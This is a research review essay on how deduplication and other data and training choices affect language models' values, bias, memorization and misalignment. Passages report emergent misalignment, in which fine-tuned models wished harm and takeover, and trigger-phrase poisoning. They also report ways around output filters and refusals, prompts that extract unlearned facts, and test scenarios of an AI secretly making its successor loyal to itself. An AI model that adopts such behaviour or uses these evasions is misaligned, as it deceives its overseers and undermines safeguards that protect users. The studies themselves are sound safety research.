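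Deduplication changes what determines a view's weight in the corpus, from how widely the view circulated to how many different texts express it. Neither reliably measures how many people hold the view. Lee and colleagues made an early form of this argument when they called duplicated examples a source of bias in training data, but they didn't measure models' opinions.

The effect on a model's behaviour is much harder to predict than the change in the mix. For one thing, copies lose force as the model learns them. If each exposure halved the gradient that the next copy produced, the total pull of 100 copies would be

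1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … ≈ 2

times that of the first copy, instead of 100 times. Forgetting between copies would restore some of the force. A hundred differently worded articles with the same stance would probably pull harder, because the model can't predict each new article as well as a text it has memorized.

The model might also learn the wording without the view, just as models trained on a single version of a biography often couldn't answer questions about the person. Or it might learn that a certain newspaper supports the tax, and express that support only when writing text like the newspaper's. Post-training then changes how the model answers opinion questions, whatever it learned before.

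Even if copies shift a model's values, removing them could make the model better or worse. Declarations of human rights, codes of conduct and notices about crisis helplines recur across the web, partly because many people endorse them. Advertisements, conspiracy theories and press releases that one organization has placed on hundreds of sites also recur. A program that matches text removes extra copies of all of these. The FineWeb experiments suggest that moderately copied pages are often good and that the most heavily copied ones are often spam. But this evidence comes from the resulting models' benchmark scores, which are a poor measure of the values in the text.

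### What the Pythia models show

Pythia, a family of open models in eight sizes, is the obvious place to test the argument. Each size has one version trained on the Pile and another trained on a deduplicated copy. According to *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024), both versions trained for the same 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. The deduplicated Pile has only 207 billion tokens, so models trained on it made about 1.45 passes.

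A passage with 100 copies in the Pile therefore had 100 exposures in one version and, if the filter caught every copy, about 1.45 on average in the other. The extra half-pass makes the pairs less suitable for studying the effects of repetition in general. It matters less for the weighting argument, because it repeats all kinds of text and does not restore the large share that copied passages had before. Researchers could also avoid the problem by comparing versions saved before the second pass, as *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the models, does for some tests of ability.

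The only published comparison of social bias in these model pairs seems to be a side result in *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* by Belem, Seshadri and colleagues (2024). The team used pairs of sentences that differed only in the pronoun, such as "We appreciate that he's here" and the same sentence with "she". They excluded sentences with words that strongly co-occur with one gender in the Pile. A model's fairness score was the share of sentence pairs on which it was neutral, meaning that it gave neither version more than 1.65 times the probability of the other.

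The table shows how the score differed in the deduplicated version of each model, in percentage points. Positive numbers mean the deduplicated version was fairer.

| Model size | Average over five test sets | Lowest and highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 million | +5.8 | +2.8 to +7.8 |
| 160 million | −2.2 | −3.7 to −1.4 |
| 410 million | −5.3 | −17.1 to +0.4 |
| 1.4 billion | −7.9 | −18.7 to −3.7 |
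| 2.8 billion | +0.8 | −1.9 to +4.6 |
| 6.9 billion | +4.0 | −3.9 to +9.4 |
| 12 billion | −4.4 | −11.7 to +1.9 |

Deduplication lowered the score in 21 of the 35 comparisons and raised it in 14, with no trend by model size. Some of the differences are large, but models trained on the same data also differ widely. On the shortest sentences, the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on the original Pile scored 12% and the 12-billion-parameter one scored 31%. With only one pair of models at each size, a ten-point difference could come from deduplication or from chance variation between training runs.

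The deduplicated version of the largest model had stronger gender preferences in both directions. On the short sentences, it favored "she" over "he" by 49 percentage points, compared with 21 for the original version. On a set of sentences about occupations, it favored "he" by 72 points, compared with 55. These results come from one pair of models, so the differences may also be due to chance.

This is a weak test of the weighting argument because nobody has established whether the duplicated text in the Pile leans towards "he" or "she", so the argument doesn't predict which way the scores should move. The *Pythia* paper also studies gender bias, but by changing the pronouns in the training data instead of comparing the deduplicated models with the others.

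Language models sometimes get stuck repeating themselves. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, tested 17 models for a simple form of this by starting from two random tokens and repeatedly adding the most probable next one, showing the model only the last two tokens each time. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model ended up repeating a single token forever in 44 of 96 trials, and its deduplicated version did so in 41. The gap was much larger between small GPT-Neo and Pythia models, which did so in 5 and 41 trials respectively, although both had trained on the Pile. Model family therefore mattered more for this behaviour than deduplication did. Vera Zúñiga warns that the Pythia result is weak evidence that deduplication has no effect, partly because the deduplicated model began a second pass through its data, and that a model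 given only two tokens may behave very differently with a normal prompt.

No one appears to have published similar comparisons for toxicity, political opinions or moral judgements. They would take little effort to run with existing questionnaires. But the Pythia models have had no post-training and are weak by current standards, so their answers to opinion questions might be too incoherent to interpret.

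### A direct test with images

Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *FairDeDup*, tested how deduplication affects bias in models that match pictures with captions. They trained one model on LAION-400M, a web collection of captioned images, and another on the half that remained after SemDeDup, a method that removes items with similar embeddings. Scores on the main standard tests fell by less than one percentage point, if at all.

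The team then asked the models to choose from 52 options what kind of person a photograph showed, such as a nurse or a dancer. For each option, they compared how often a model recognized people from two groups. The table gives the average gap, where zero means equal recognition. The last column is for the team's own method, also called FairDeDup. From each set of similar images, it keeps the one closest to the group least represented among the images kept so far.

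| Groups compared | All images | SemDeDup | FairDeDup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masculine and feminine appearance | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.109 |
| Lighter and darker skin | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.105 |
| Middle-aged and younger | 0.063 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Middle-aged and older | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.087 |

SemDeDup widened the gaps for gender and skin tone but slightly narrowed those for age. The largest gender gap for any one option rose from 0.303 to 0.346 with SemDeDup but fell to 0.298 with FairDeDup. Choosing which copy to keep can therefore matter as much as deciding to remove copies.

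Slyman and colleagues also checked whether SemDeDup changes the mix of people shown, using a smaller set of photographs with labels for the people in them. The share showing people outside the majority gender group fell from 32.9% to 31.9%, a small shift that fits the weighting argument. SemDeDup also removes different pictures of similar scenes, so the result is weaker evidence about exact copies. Every model made 16 passes over its own dataset, so the models trained on half the images got half as many updates, and some of the difference in bias could come from this shorter training.

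### Does the mix of training text affect behaviour?

The weighting argument also assumes, with better evidence, that a model's behaviour depends on the proportions of different kinds of text in its training data. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026), researchers trained small models on a corpus in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences significantly reduced the models' bias. Removing the same number of other sentences hurt performance about equally but didn't reduce bias as much, so the extra reduction came from the content of the removed sentences.

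Filtering training data for one property can also change another. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that removing toxic documents made a model produce less toxic text but also made it worse at recognizing toxicity. Filtering for quality made the model produce more toxic text. Deduplication also filters data for reasons unrelated to values, so it could have similar side effects.

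A worse base model also doesn't always lead to a worse final one. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025, *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*) trained one-billion-parameter models on different proportions of toxic text. More toxic text made the base models more toxic, but it also gave them a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, which made toxicity easier to suppress afterwards. After that correction, the models trained on toxic text had a better balance between low toxicity and general ability. If duplicated text shifts a base model's values, the shift could therefore shrink or even reverse by the time the model becomes an assistant.

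These studies changed which texts were in the corpus, as did experiments that pretrained models on documents about how AI systems behave. None of them varied how many times a text was repeated.

### Misalignment during longer fine-tuning

Fine-tuning sets are small enough for researchers to know exactly how many times a model was trained on each example. Much of the relevant work concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. In the first demonstration in 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, and its answers then included wishes to harm people and take over the world.

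Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for this effect in 12 open models with up to 671 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and another on secure code. Both copies then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another model rated the completions. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which were among the largest models, gave significantly worse completions after training on insecure code than after training on secure code in both of two training runs. Three other models showed the effect in one run.

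Misalignment appeared late in training. The two researchers saved each model several times during training and looked for the last version without significant misalignment. On average, that version had already learned 93% of the insecure-coding task. Stopping there kept at least 90% of what the model had learned in five of the seven affected runs, and 75% and 87% in the other two. Some of these versions may already have been misaligned, but too slightly for the difference to be significant. Early stopping worked less reliably when the researchers trained models on medical data, where the task is closer to the harmful behaviour.

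Schreiber and Goldstein trained their "overtrained" models for only one epoch, so the models saw the same behaviour thousands of times, each time in a different text. In one run, the last safe version of DeepSeek-V3.1 came after 8 steps of 128 examples, when it had seen 1,024 different examples once each. The misalignment that followed came from further training on new examples.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, trained for several epochs. They identified 20 internal features that affected how misaligned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model was, and penalized changes to those features in the harmful direction during fine-tuning. After one pass over 5,900 examples of bad financial advice, the model without the penalty gave misaligned answers to 40% of the test prompts. A strong penalty reduced this to 2.8%, although 12% of the answers became incoherent.

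With further passes, misalignment gradually returned even under strong penalties. Freezing the later layers of the model did not prevent this. Penalizing a second set of features, found in the model after it had become misaligned again, kept misalignment lower. The model had apparently learned to produce the same behaviour through features that the original penalty did not cover.

This result shows that more passes can weaken a safeguard, but it doesn't isolate the effect of repetition. Each extra pass also added training steps, and the longer runs used a different learning-rate schedule. Ustaomeroglu and Qu would have needed a run with the same number of steps on new bad advice to tell whether repeated examples were any worse than new ones.

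Misalignment may depend on how thoroughly the model has learned the task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment mostly rose as the loss on the training data fell. None of the several learning-rate schedules they tried produced a clearly better-behaved model at the same loss. If this also held for repeated data, extra passes would increase misalignment as long as they lowered the training loss. But a model can also lower that loss by memorizing the exact wording of a few examples, and it is unclear whether this would affect its behaviour in other conversations in the same way.

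### How far a learned behaviour spreads

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied how behaviour spreads from one subject to another. They fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject, such as medicine, and then measured the same behaviour on others, such as cooking or home repairs. Across models and training settings, the two rates approximately followed

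Φ⁻¹(p_other) = α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

where p_trained is the rate on the subject used in training and p_other the rate on another subject. Φ⁻¹ is the function that converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes about 1.28. The constants α and β depend on the pair of subjects.

With illustrative values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical answers half the time would give unsafe answers on the other subject about 31% of the time. If longer training raised the medical rate to 90%, the rate on the other subject would rise to about 61%. Changing the number of epochs, the learning rate or the weight decay mostly moved models along the same line. Extra passes therefore seem to spread a behaviour only by strengthening it on the original subject. Training only the last three layers did change the line for unsafe behaviour,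 so less of it spread at the same medical rate.

We can't tell from the formula whether ten passes over one example move a model as far along the line as ten different examples would. The formula was also less accurate for models not used to fit it, especially for unsafe behaviour, where it typically explained about two thirds of the variation.

Other work suggests that any effect of copied text would be strongest on similar prompts. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that models gave more harmful answers to prompts whose internal representations were closer to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Misalignment was about half as frequent, on average, when the same content took the form of code instead of advice. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and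 Training Methods*, found that misalignment carried over more strongly to the same kind of request on a new subject than to a new kind of request on the same subject. By analogy, copies of an opinion piece might affect how a model writes other opinion pieces more than how it summarizes the news, though neither team tested this.

Examples also differ in how much they affect a model's behaviour. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), removing 20% of the harmful examples from a fine-tuning set could lower the misalignment rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which examples the researchers removed. Repeating a text a hundred times could therefore have a large effect or almost none, even among texts with the same stance.

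Some apparent changes in values may come from superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately. When the researchers evened out a superficial difference between the good and bad examples without changing their meaning, the model could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Copies share all their superficial features, including length and layout, so a test of the weighting argument also has to control for those features.

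### Does the number of copies matter, or their share?

Adding ordinary text to a corpus lowers a copied document's share of it without changing the number of copies. Some evidence suggests that the effect of repetition depends on the share rather than the number of copies. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that misalignment depended on the fraction of incorrect answers in a fine-tuning mix of correct and incorrect ones. Similarly, in the Hubble experiments, the same number of copies produced weaker memorization in a larger corpus.

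Research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data, suggests the opposite. In 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute taught models to respond abnormally to a rare trigger phrase. A few hundred planted documents were enough, and this number stayed nearly constant as the models and their training data grew, so the planted documents made up a much smaller share of the largest corpora.

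These findings may fit together if what matters is the share among texts on the same subject. Suppose a model trains on a documents that support a view and b documents that oppose it, and expresses the view with probability

p = a / (a + b)

In the tax example, a is 100 and b is 50, so p is 67% before deduplication and 2% afterwards. Adding unrelated text, such as a million pages about gardening, changes neither a nor b, so p stays the same. Adding another 450 articles against the tax lowers p from 67% to 17%. A rare trigger phrase appears only in the planted documents, so ordinary text contains no competing response to it, and b is zero however much ordinary text there is.

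This sketch leaves out forgetting, which probably contributes to the dilution in Hubble, and treats a copy as equal to a new document. Larger models, which usually go with larger corpora, also need fewer exposures to memorize a text, which may have helped keep the number of poisoned documents needed constant. But the sketch suggests that copies are most likely to shift a model's behaviour on obscure subjects, where little other text competes with them.

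The documents planted in the poisoning experiment shared a trigger phrase and a pattern, but their text otherwise differed. The result is therefore not direct evidence about copies, and ordinary deduplication would not have removed the documents.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

To test the weighting argument, researchers could invent a policy question that nobody has written about and insert documents about it into a pretraining corpus. Every run would include the same 100 documents against the policy, each worded differently. The documents in favor would vary as follows.

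| Run | Distinct documents in favor | Copies of each | Total in favor | Training tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Originals | 10 | 1 | 10 | 100 billion |
| Copies | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 100 billion |
| Varied texts | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 100 billion |
| Copies, longer training | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 200 billion |
| More copies, longer training | 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 200 billion |

Comparing "Originals" with "Copies" would show what deduplication changes. If "Varied texts" shifted the model's answers much more than "Copies" did, the model would need training on different wordings of a view before adopting it, and deduplication would matter less for values than one would expect from the arithmetic. The longer runs would show whether further training on other text weakens the effect, and whether keeping the share of copies constant prevents this.

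The researchers would have to spread the inserted documents evenly through training and match their length and layout. They would then ask each model new questions about the policy and related subjects, and check separately whether it could recite the documents. Repeating the questions after identical post-training would show whether any shift persists in an assistant. They would need to train each model with several random seeds, given how much the Pythia models varied when the data stayed the same. Hubble has shown that training one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens is feasible for this kind of study.

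A version that needs less compute could use the insecure-code data of Schreiber and Goldstein. One model would make a single pass over all 5,400 examples, and another would make ten passes over 540 of them, which takes about the same number of steps. A third would see those 540 examples once each, mixed with 4,860 examples of secure code. If the model with ten passes became as misaligned as the first, repeating a few texts would be enough to change its behaviour. If it learned to recite the 540 examples but behaved normally elsewhere, the broader change would depend on the variety of examples.

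## Fixes for memorized text during and after training

Deduplication changes the data before training. Developers can also change how the model trains on the data, or alter the finished model or its output. Some of these fixes protect text that appears only once, which deduplication can't do. But duplicates left in the data weaken most of them, so they work better alongside deduplication than as a replacement for it.

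### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can change the finished model. In ordinary training, each step averages the gradients of the examples in a batch. Private training first shortens every gradient that is longer than a fixed limit C and then adds random noise:

step = (1/B) × (clip(g₁) + clip(g₂) + … + clip(g_B) + noise)

clip(g) = g × min(1, C/‖g‖)

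Here B is the number of examples in the batch and ‖g‖ is the length of a gradient. Removing one example changes the sum by at most C, and the noise is large enough to hide a change of that size. The model still learns patterns that many examples share, because their gradients add up while the noise stays the same.

This gives a formal guarantee. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one example. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

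Pr[training on D gives a model in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[training on D′ gives a model in S] + δ

A smaller ε gives a stronger guarantee, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. Suppose one example contains a random seven-digit phone number. If the model is trained without that example, an attacker has a one in ten million chance of guessing the number. With ε = 2, e^ε is about 7.4, so training on the example can raise this chance to at most 7.4 in ten million, plus δ. The limit holds for any attack, including future ones.

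*The Secret Sharer* (2018) describes an early test in which researchers planted one secret in a small text collection and trained seven private models with different values of ε. They found no memorization of the secret, even in a model with an ε of 200 million, which is far too large to guarantee anything. Clipping and noise can therefore suppress memorization in practice without a meaningful guarantee. The best private model's loss on new text was only 10% higher than that of a model trained normally.

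### Why copies weaken the guarantee

The guarantee covers one example at a time, and the calculation of ε counts each copy as a separate example. Removing a text with k copies therefore takes k changes to the training set. Each change can multiply a probability by up to e^ε, so together they can multiply it by

e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε = e^(kε)

The guarantee for a text with k copies is thus about as weak as if ε were k times as large. For the phone number, with ε = 2, it loosens quickly:

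| Copies | Largest possible factor | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.0000007 |
| 5 | 22,000 | 0.002 |
| 8 | 8.9 million | 0.89 |
| 9 | 66 million | no limit |

The table leaves out δ, which also grows, by a factor of about 3,400 for five copies. These figures are upper limits, so a private model may well fail to learn a number with nine copies, but the guarantee no longer rules out its learning the number.

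Copies cause this problem because the developer usually doesn't know which examples belong together, whereas the developer knows about extra epochs and includes every pass when calculating ε. Deduplicating first restores the guarantee for the copies that the filter finds, but it doesn't help a person whose number is on 200 otherwise unrelated pages. To protect that person, the developer would have to group all 200 pages and limit their combined influence.

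### What privacy costs in knowledge

Google's VaultGemma has 1 billion parameters and was trained with a formal privacy guarantee of ε = 2. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), it was the largest open-weight model yet trained from the start with such a guarantee. Its developers detected no exact or approximate memorization, but they acknowledge that it is less capable than models trained without such a guarantee.

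*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured part of that gap by checking the facts in the models' output. VaultGemma stated a larger share of inaccurate facts than every ordinary Gemma model in the comparison. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same mix of data as VaultGemma but has about twice as many parameters, and Gemma 3 1B is the same size but belongs to a later generation. No single comparison isolates the effect of privacy, but VaultGemma was less accurate in all of them.

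Some loss of this kind is unavoidable because the training procedure can't distinguish a stranger's phone number from a minor composer's birthplace. If each appears in one example, the same limit applies to both.

### Leaving some tokens out of the loss

The goldfish loss leaves a small share of tokens out of the loss calculation. The model still uses these tokens as context for later ones, but it is never trained to predict them. When it reproduces the passage, it has to predict each omitted token without that training, and a wrong prediction can make the output diverge from the original.

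If training skips one token in 50 at random, about 64% of 50-token passages contain at least one skipped token. Skipping one in ten would raise this to over 99%, but the model would lose a tenth of its training signal.

The gaps also have to fall in the same places in every copy, or the model would learn the missing token from another copy. The program therefore hashes the preceding tokens to decide whether to skip the next one, so exact copies get the same gaps.

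Goldfish loss uses a hash of the preceding tokens to choose which tokens to skip in training, so it can skip different tokens in near-duplicates. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a large open model pretrained with this loss, names this as the method's key limitation. Apertus hashes the preceding 50 tokens, so one changed word can change which of the next 50 tokens are skipped. If training skips 2% of tokens and the choices differ between two versions of a text, only 0.04% would be skipped in both. The model would then learn almost every token from one version or the other. A new headline affects only the first 50 tokens after it, but a template with a different name or date every few lines changes which tokens are skipped across the whole page. Deduplication filters also tend to miss such pages.

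The Apertus team found that some of the highest memorization scores came from repetitive, templated text. They consider this less of a copyright and privacy risk than memorizing literary passages.

### Keeping memorized text in removable parts

A developer can try to control where in the network memorization happens rather than prevent it. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) sets some neurons aside for memorization. Each text has an identifier that determines which of these neurons are active, so every repeat of the text uses the same group. Other texts seldom change that group, so the memory of the text can build up there. The neurons that all texts share learn more general patterns. After training, the developer removes the set-aside neurons.

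The tests used models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 1 billion and 2 billion tokens. Memorization was judged by the gap between the loss on training text and the loss on new text, and the method closed at least half of that gap, but not all of it. The models also predicted new text better than models trained on deduplicated data, so the method kept some of the benefit of repetition. But the training runs were very short, with fewer than three tokens per parameter. Near-duplicates could also be a problem, because two versions of a page might activate different groups of neurons and leave their common wording to be stored in the shared neurons.

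*Co-LMLM* (2026) keeps facts in a memory outside the network, which the model queries as it generates text. Deleting the relevant entries made the model's answers about the deleted facts statistically indistinguishable from those of a model that never had those facts, with no loss of general ability. This depends on finding every entry for a fact, and a fact that appears in many documents may have many entries.

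### Filtering the output

An output filter checks what a model generates without changing the model. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot, for example, has an option to block suggestions that match public code. *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) showed that such a filter may offer little protection.

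Because Copilot's exact method is secret, the team built its own filter. Before the model outputs a token, the program checks whether that token would complete a ten-token sequence from the training data. If so, it sets the token's probability to zero and the model chooses another. A Bloom filter makes the check fast. For the 800-gigabyte Pile, the filter took up 40.5 gigabytes when it covered every ten-token sequence and 1.6 gigabytes when it covered only the repeated ones. The smaller version doesn't protect text that appears only once.

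Even a perfect filter of this kind lets near-copies through. When it blocks "and", the model may output "&" instead. The context is still almost identical to the memorized passage, so the model keeps reproducing it. Five well-placed changes are enough to get a 50-token passage past the filter, and most readers would hardly notice them. The models in the experiment also introduced spelling mistakes and changed punctuation or spacing.

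Users can get around a filter without meaning to. Copilot refused to complete a well-known function from the video game *Quake* when given its opening lines. When the variables were given French names, Copilot produced the rest of the function, also with French names. It also produced the whole function when each line began with a comment symbol.

An exact filter may miss a large share of memorized output. Ippolito and colleagues found up to twice as many memorized passages when they also counted near-copies. In the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), approximate memorization was about 24 times as common as exact memorization, though the overall rates were lower than for earlier models. Blocking near-copies would help, but it would also block more text that isn't memorized.

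Filtering out memorized wording cannot stop a model from stating a private fact in new words. Wei and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Hubble model on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies. For the most repeated biographies, the model picked a missing detail from a list of options 89% of the time when given the rest of the biography, compared with 100% for the model trained on exact copies. When the prompt contained only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies.

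### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training adds post-training examples in which the model declines to reproduce protected text or reveal personal details. It takes few resources and, unlike a filter, lets the model respond to the intent of a request. In the Harry Potter tests, GPT-4.1 soon refused to continue, but the researchers got around Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, looked for traces of memorized text inside models that no longer recited it. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activations to distinguish memorized passages, such as the opening of a software licence, from rewritten versions that the model couldn't recite. They then tested the classifier on passages it hadn't seen. In a small model trained to recall one planted sentence, the classifier was still 100% accurate after each of five treatments,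 including refusal training.

The classifier's result shows that some trace of the text remains, but not that anyone could recover the text from it. Removing the signal the classifier used hardly affected the model's ability to recite. An untrained model, which can't have memorized anything, also showed a signal more than half as strong as the trained model's.

### Unlearning, and the trials on Hubble

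Unlearning changes a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain text. Retraining without the text would achieve this, but it is far too expensive to repeat for every request. A simple substitute is to keep training with a modified loss:

L = loss on text to keep − λ × loss on text to forget

Lowering L makes the unwanted text less probable, and λ controls the strength of this effect. But the same weights also encode other things, so lowering L can also damage what the model should keep. Newer methods reduce the damage by limiting how much the model changes, disrupting its internal representation of the text, or training it to give a plausible alternative answer.

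The Hubble models are well suited to testing methods for removing memorized text, because the number of times each inserted text was repeated is known and there are matching models trained without those texts. Wei and colleagues used the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. From the book passages and biographies that appeared 256 times each in its training data, they tried to remove half the texts while keeping the other half. A perfect method would make the model respond to the removed texts as it would to text it wasn't trained on, and leave everything else unchanged.

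Even after a search over many settings, none of the three methods tested could weaken the model's memory of the targeted texts without also weakening its memory of texts it was supposed to keep. All three also made the model worse on similar texts it had never seen. The methods apparently removed knowledge about this kind of text in general instead of the chosen passages. Specifying which similar texts to keep did not solve the problem, and two of the methods did worse. All the targeted texts had 256 copies in the training data, so the trials don't show whether a text with four copies would be easier to remove.

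Standard benchmarks can miss other side effects of unlearning. *Probing Hidden Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and Fleming, 2025) reports that, in the worst case, unlearned models gave irrelevant or nonsensical responses to 98.7% of test cases that the original model could answer.

Removing a text's wording from a model seems easier than removing its content. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) tested a newer method on news articles. The method lowered word-for-word reproduction to the level of a retrained model and kept 91% of the original model's general usefulness. When the test used questions about the articles, no method reached the retrained model's level while keeping more than two thirds of that usefulness.

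Even a perfect unlearning method would fail to remove memorized text if copies of it remained in the training data. In *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026), researchers deleted one image from a training set and retrained the model from scratch. They could still recover similar images, because the new model had trained on those too. The experiment used small image models, but the same reasoning applies to text. If a page has 50 near-duplicates, the best result a developer can get by unlearning one of them is a model that has trained on the other 49.

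### Recovering facts that a model had supposedly forgotten

In December 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* reported that researchers had recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests. The figure comes from *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), for which Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues ran experiments at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, using a small model and invented facts.

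Researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors. They then used four methods to remove what it had learned about two of them, who accounted for 40 questions. Another model wrote prompts to draw out the answers and revised the ones that failed. Some prompts assigned the model a role or claimed an academic purpose, while others rephrased the question or asked the model to complete a statement. A third model scored how much of the answer each response revealed, from 0 to 1, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful extraction.

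| Unlearning method | Forget quality | Success with direct questions | Success with multiple choice | Average over eight kinds of prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NPO | 0.919 | 77.5% | 47.5% | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 80.0% | 50.0% | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 80.0% | 45.0% | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 82.5% | 70.0% | 84.3% |

The average success rate was 87.5% before unlearning, so the headline figure comes from the method that lowered it least, but even the best method lowered it by only about 15 points.

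The standard score for this benchmark, forget quality, comes from a statistical test for differences between the unlearned model and one that never trained on the two authors. A value near 1 means the test found no clear difference. With only 40 questions, the test can easily miss a real difference, so a high score is weak evidence that the model has forgotten anything.

The success rates are uncertain too. A person who checked ten responses agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. In two of the other three, the model had given a plausible but wrong answer that counted as a success. Some correct answers could also be guesses. The paper's example of a recovered fact is that the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model could guess from his name. Running the same prompts on a model that had never trained on the two authors would show how often guessing works.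 The study provides good evidence that unlearning had little effect on responses to these prompts, but it doesn't show that the models still knew 84.3% of the facts.

### Is the information gone or only hidden?

Evidence from inside the models is harder to attribute to guessing. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that received a perfect score for forgetting because it answered questions about people's postcodes with nonsense. The researchers still recovered 97% of the postcodes by examining the probabilities the model gave to the relevant tokens.

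Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) studied models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and concluded that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (凤凰网, 2026), some of the models scored close to 25% on a four-option test, about what guessing would produce. But when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct one first on most of the questions they had known before. In several models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons brought back some of the suppressed answers.

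The same report describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers fine-tuned unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts. Accuracy on other forgotten facts, which the models could not infer from the first ones, returned to 88% of its original level. This is strong evidence that the facts were still in the weights. These studies tested facts rather than long passages, so they don't show that a model could recite a whole page again after such fine-tuning.

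### How the fixes compare with deduplication

| Fix | Text that appears once | Text found only after training | Main cost | Does the text leave the weights? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deduplication | No protection | Requires retraining | A little computation before training | The model memorizes less repeated text |
| Differential privacy | Formal limit on its influence | Already protected, if it had few copies | A less knowledgeable model | The model memorizes very little |
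| Goldfish loss | Gaps in what the model learns | Already protected, if its copies were identical | Some lost training signal | Only the skipped tokens stay out |
| Removable neurons | Little evidence so far | Already protected, as far as the method worked | A more complex training run | Partly |
| Output filter | Blocks exact copies if the list includes it | The developer can add it at once | A check at every token | No, only suppressed |
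| Refusal training | Can cover it | Requires some further training | Some refusals of harmless requests | No, only suppressed |
| Unlearning | Can target it | Requires some further training | Damage to related knowledge | Mostly suppressed in tests so far |

Deduplication is the cheapest way to prevent much of the memorization, and it cut verbatim copying about tenfold in the direct comparison. It helps least when a problem is discovered after training, such as when someone asks a company to delete their personal data. A filter can then block the known wording within hours, and unlearning can make the information harder to obtain, but only retraining without the data reliably removes it. For all three, the developer also has to find the other copies, using the same search tools as deduplication.

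The difference between removing and suppressing text matters most for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads one can run it without the filter, read its internal probabilities, or fine-tune it until it stops refusing. The developer also can't change copies people have already downloaded. The only dependable protection is therefore what the developer does before releasing the weights.

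## Changing the data or post-training the model to correct misaligned behaviour

Misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users or resisting shutdown, is harder to trace to particular texts than a memorized passage is, because documents with no wording in common can encourage it. One suspected source is the large amount of fiction, news and research on the web in which AI systems lie or seize power. A model trained on this writing may predict that "an AI assistant" will do the same, which researchers call self-fulfilling misalignment.

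### Training models on different text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. Each trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The baseline used ordinary text. For the second model, a keyword filter removed about 9% of the web text, taking out documents that used AI research terms or described intelligent machines negatively. The other two trained on the unfiltered text plus machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The systems acted well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

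The team then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one, an AI designing its successor can either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own goals. The added documents portrayed scenarios like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer before any post-training.

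| Training data | Main questions | Held-out questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents on misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents on aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

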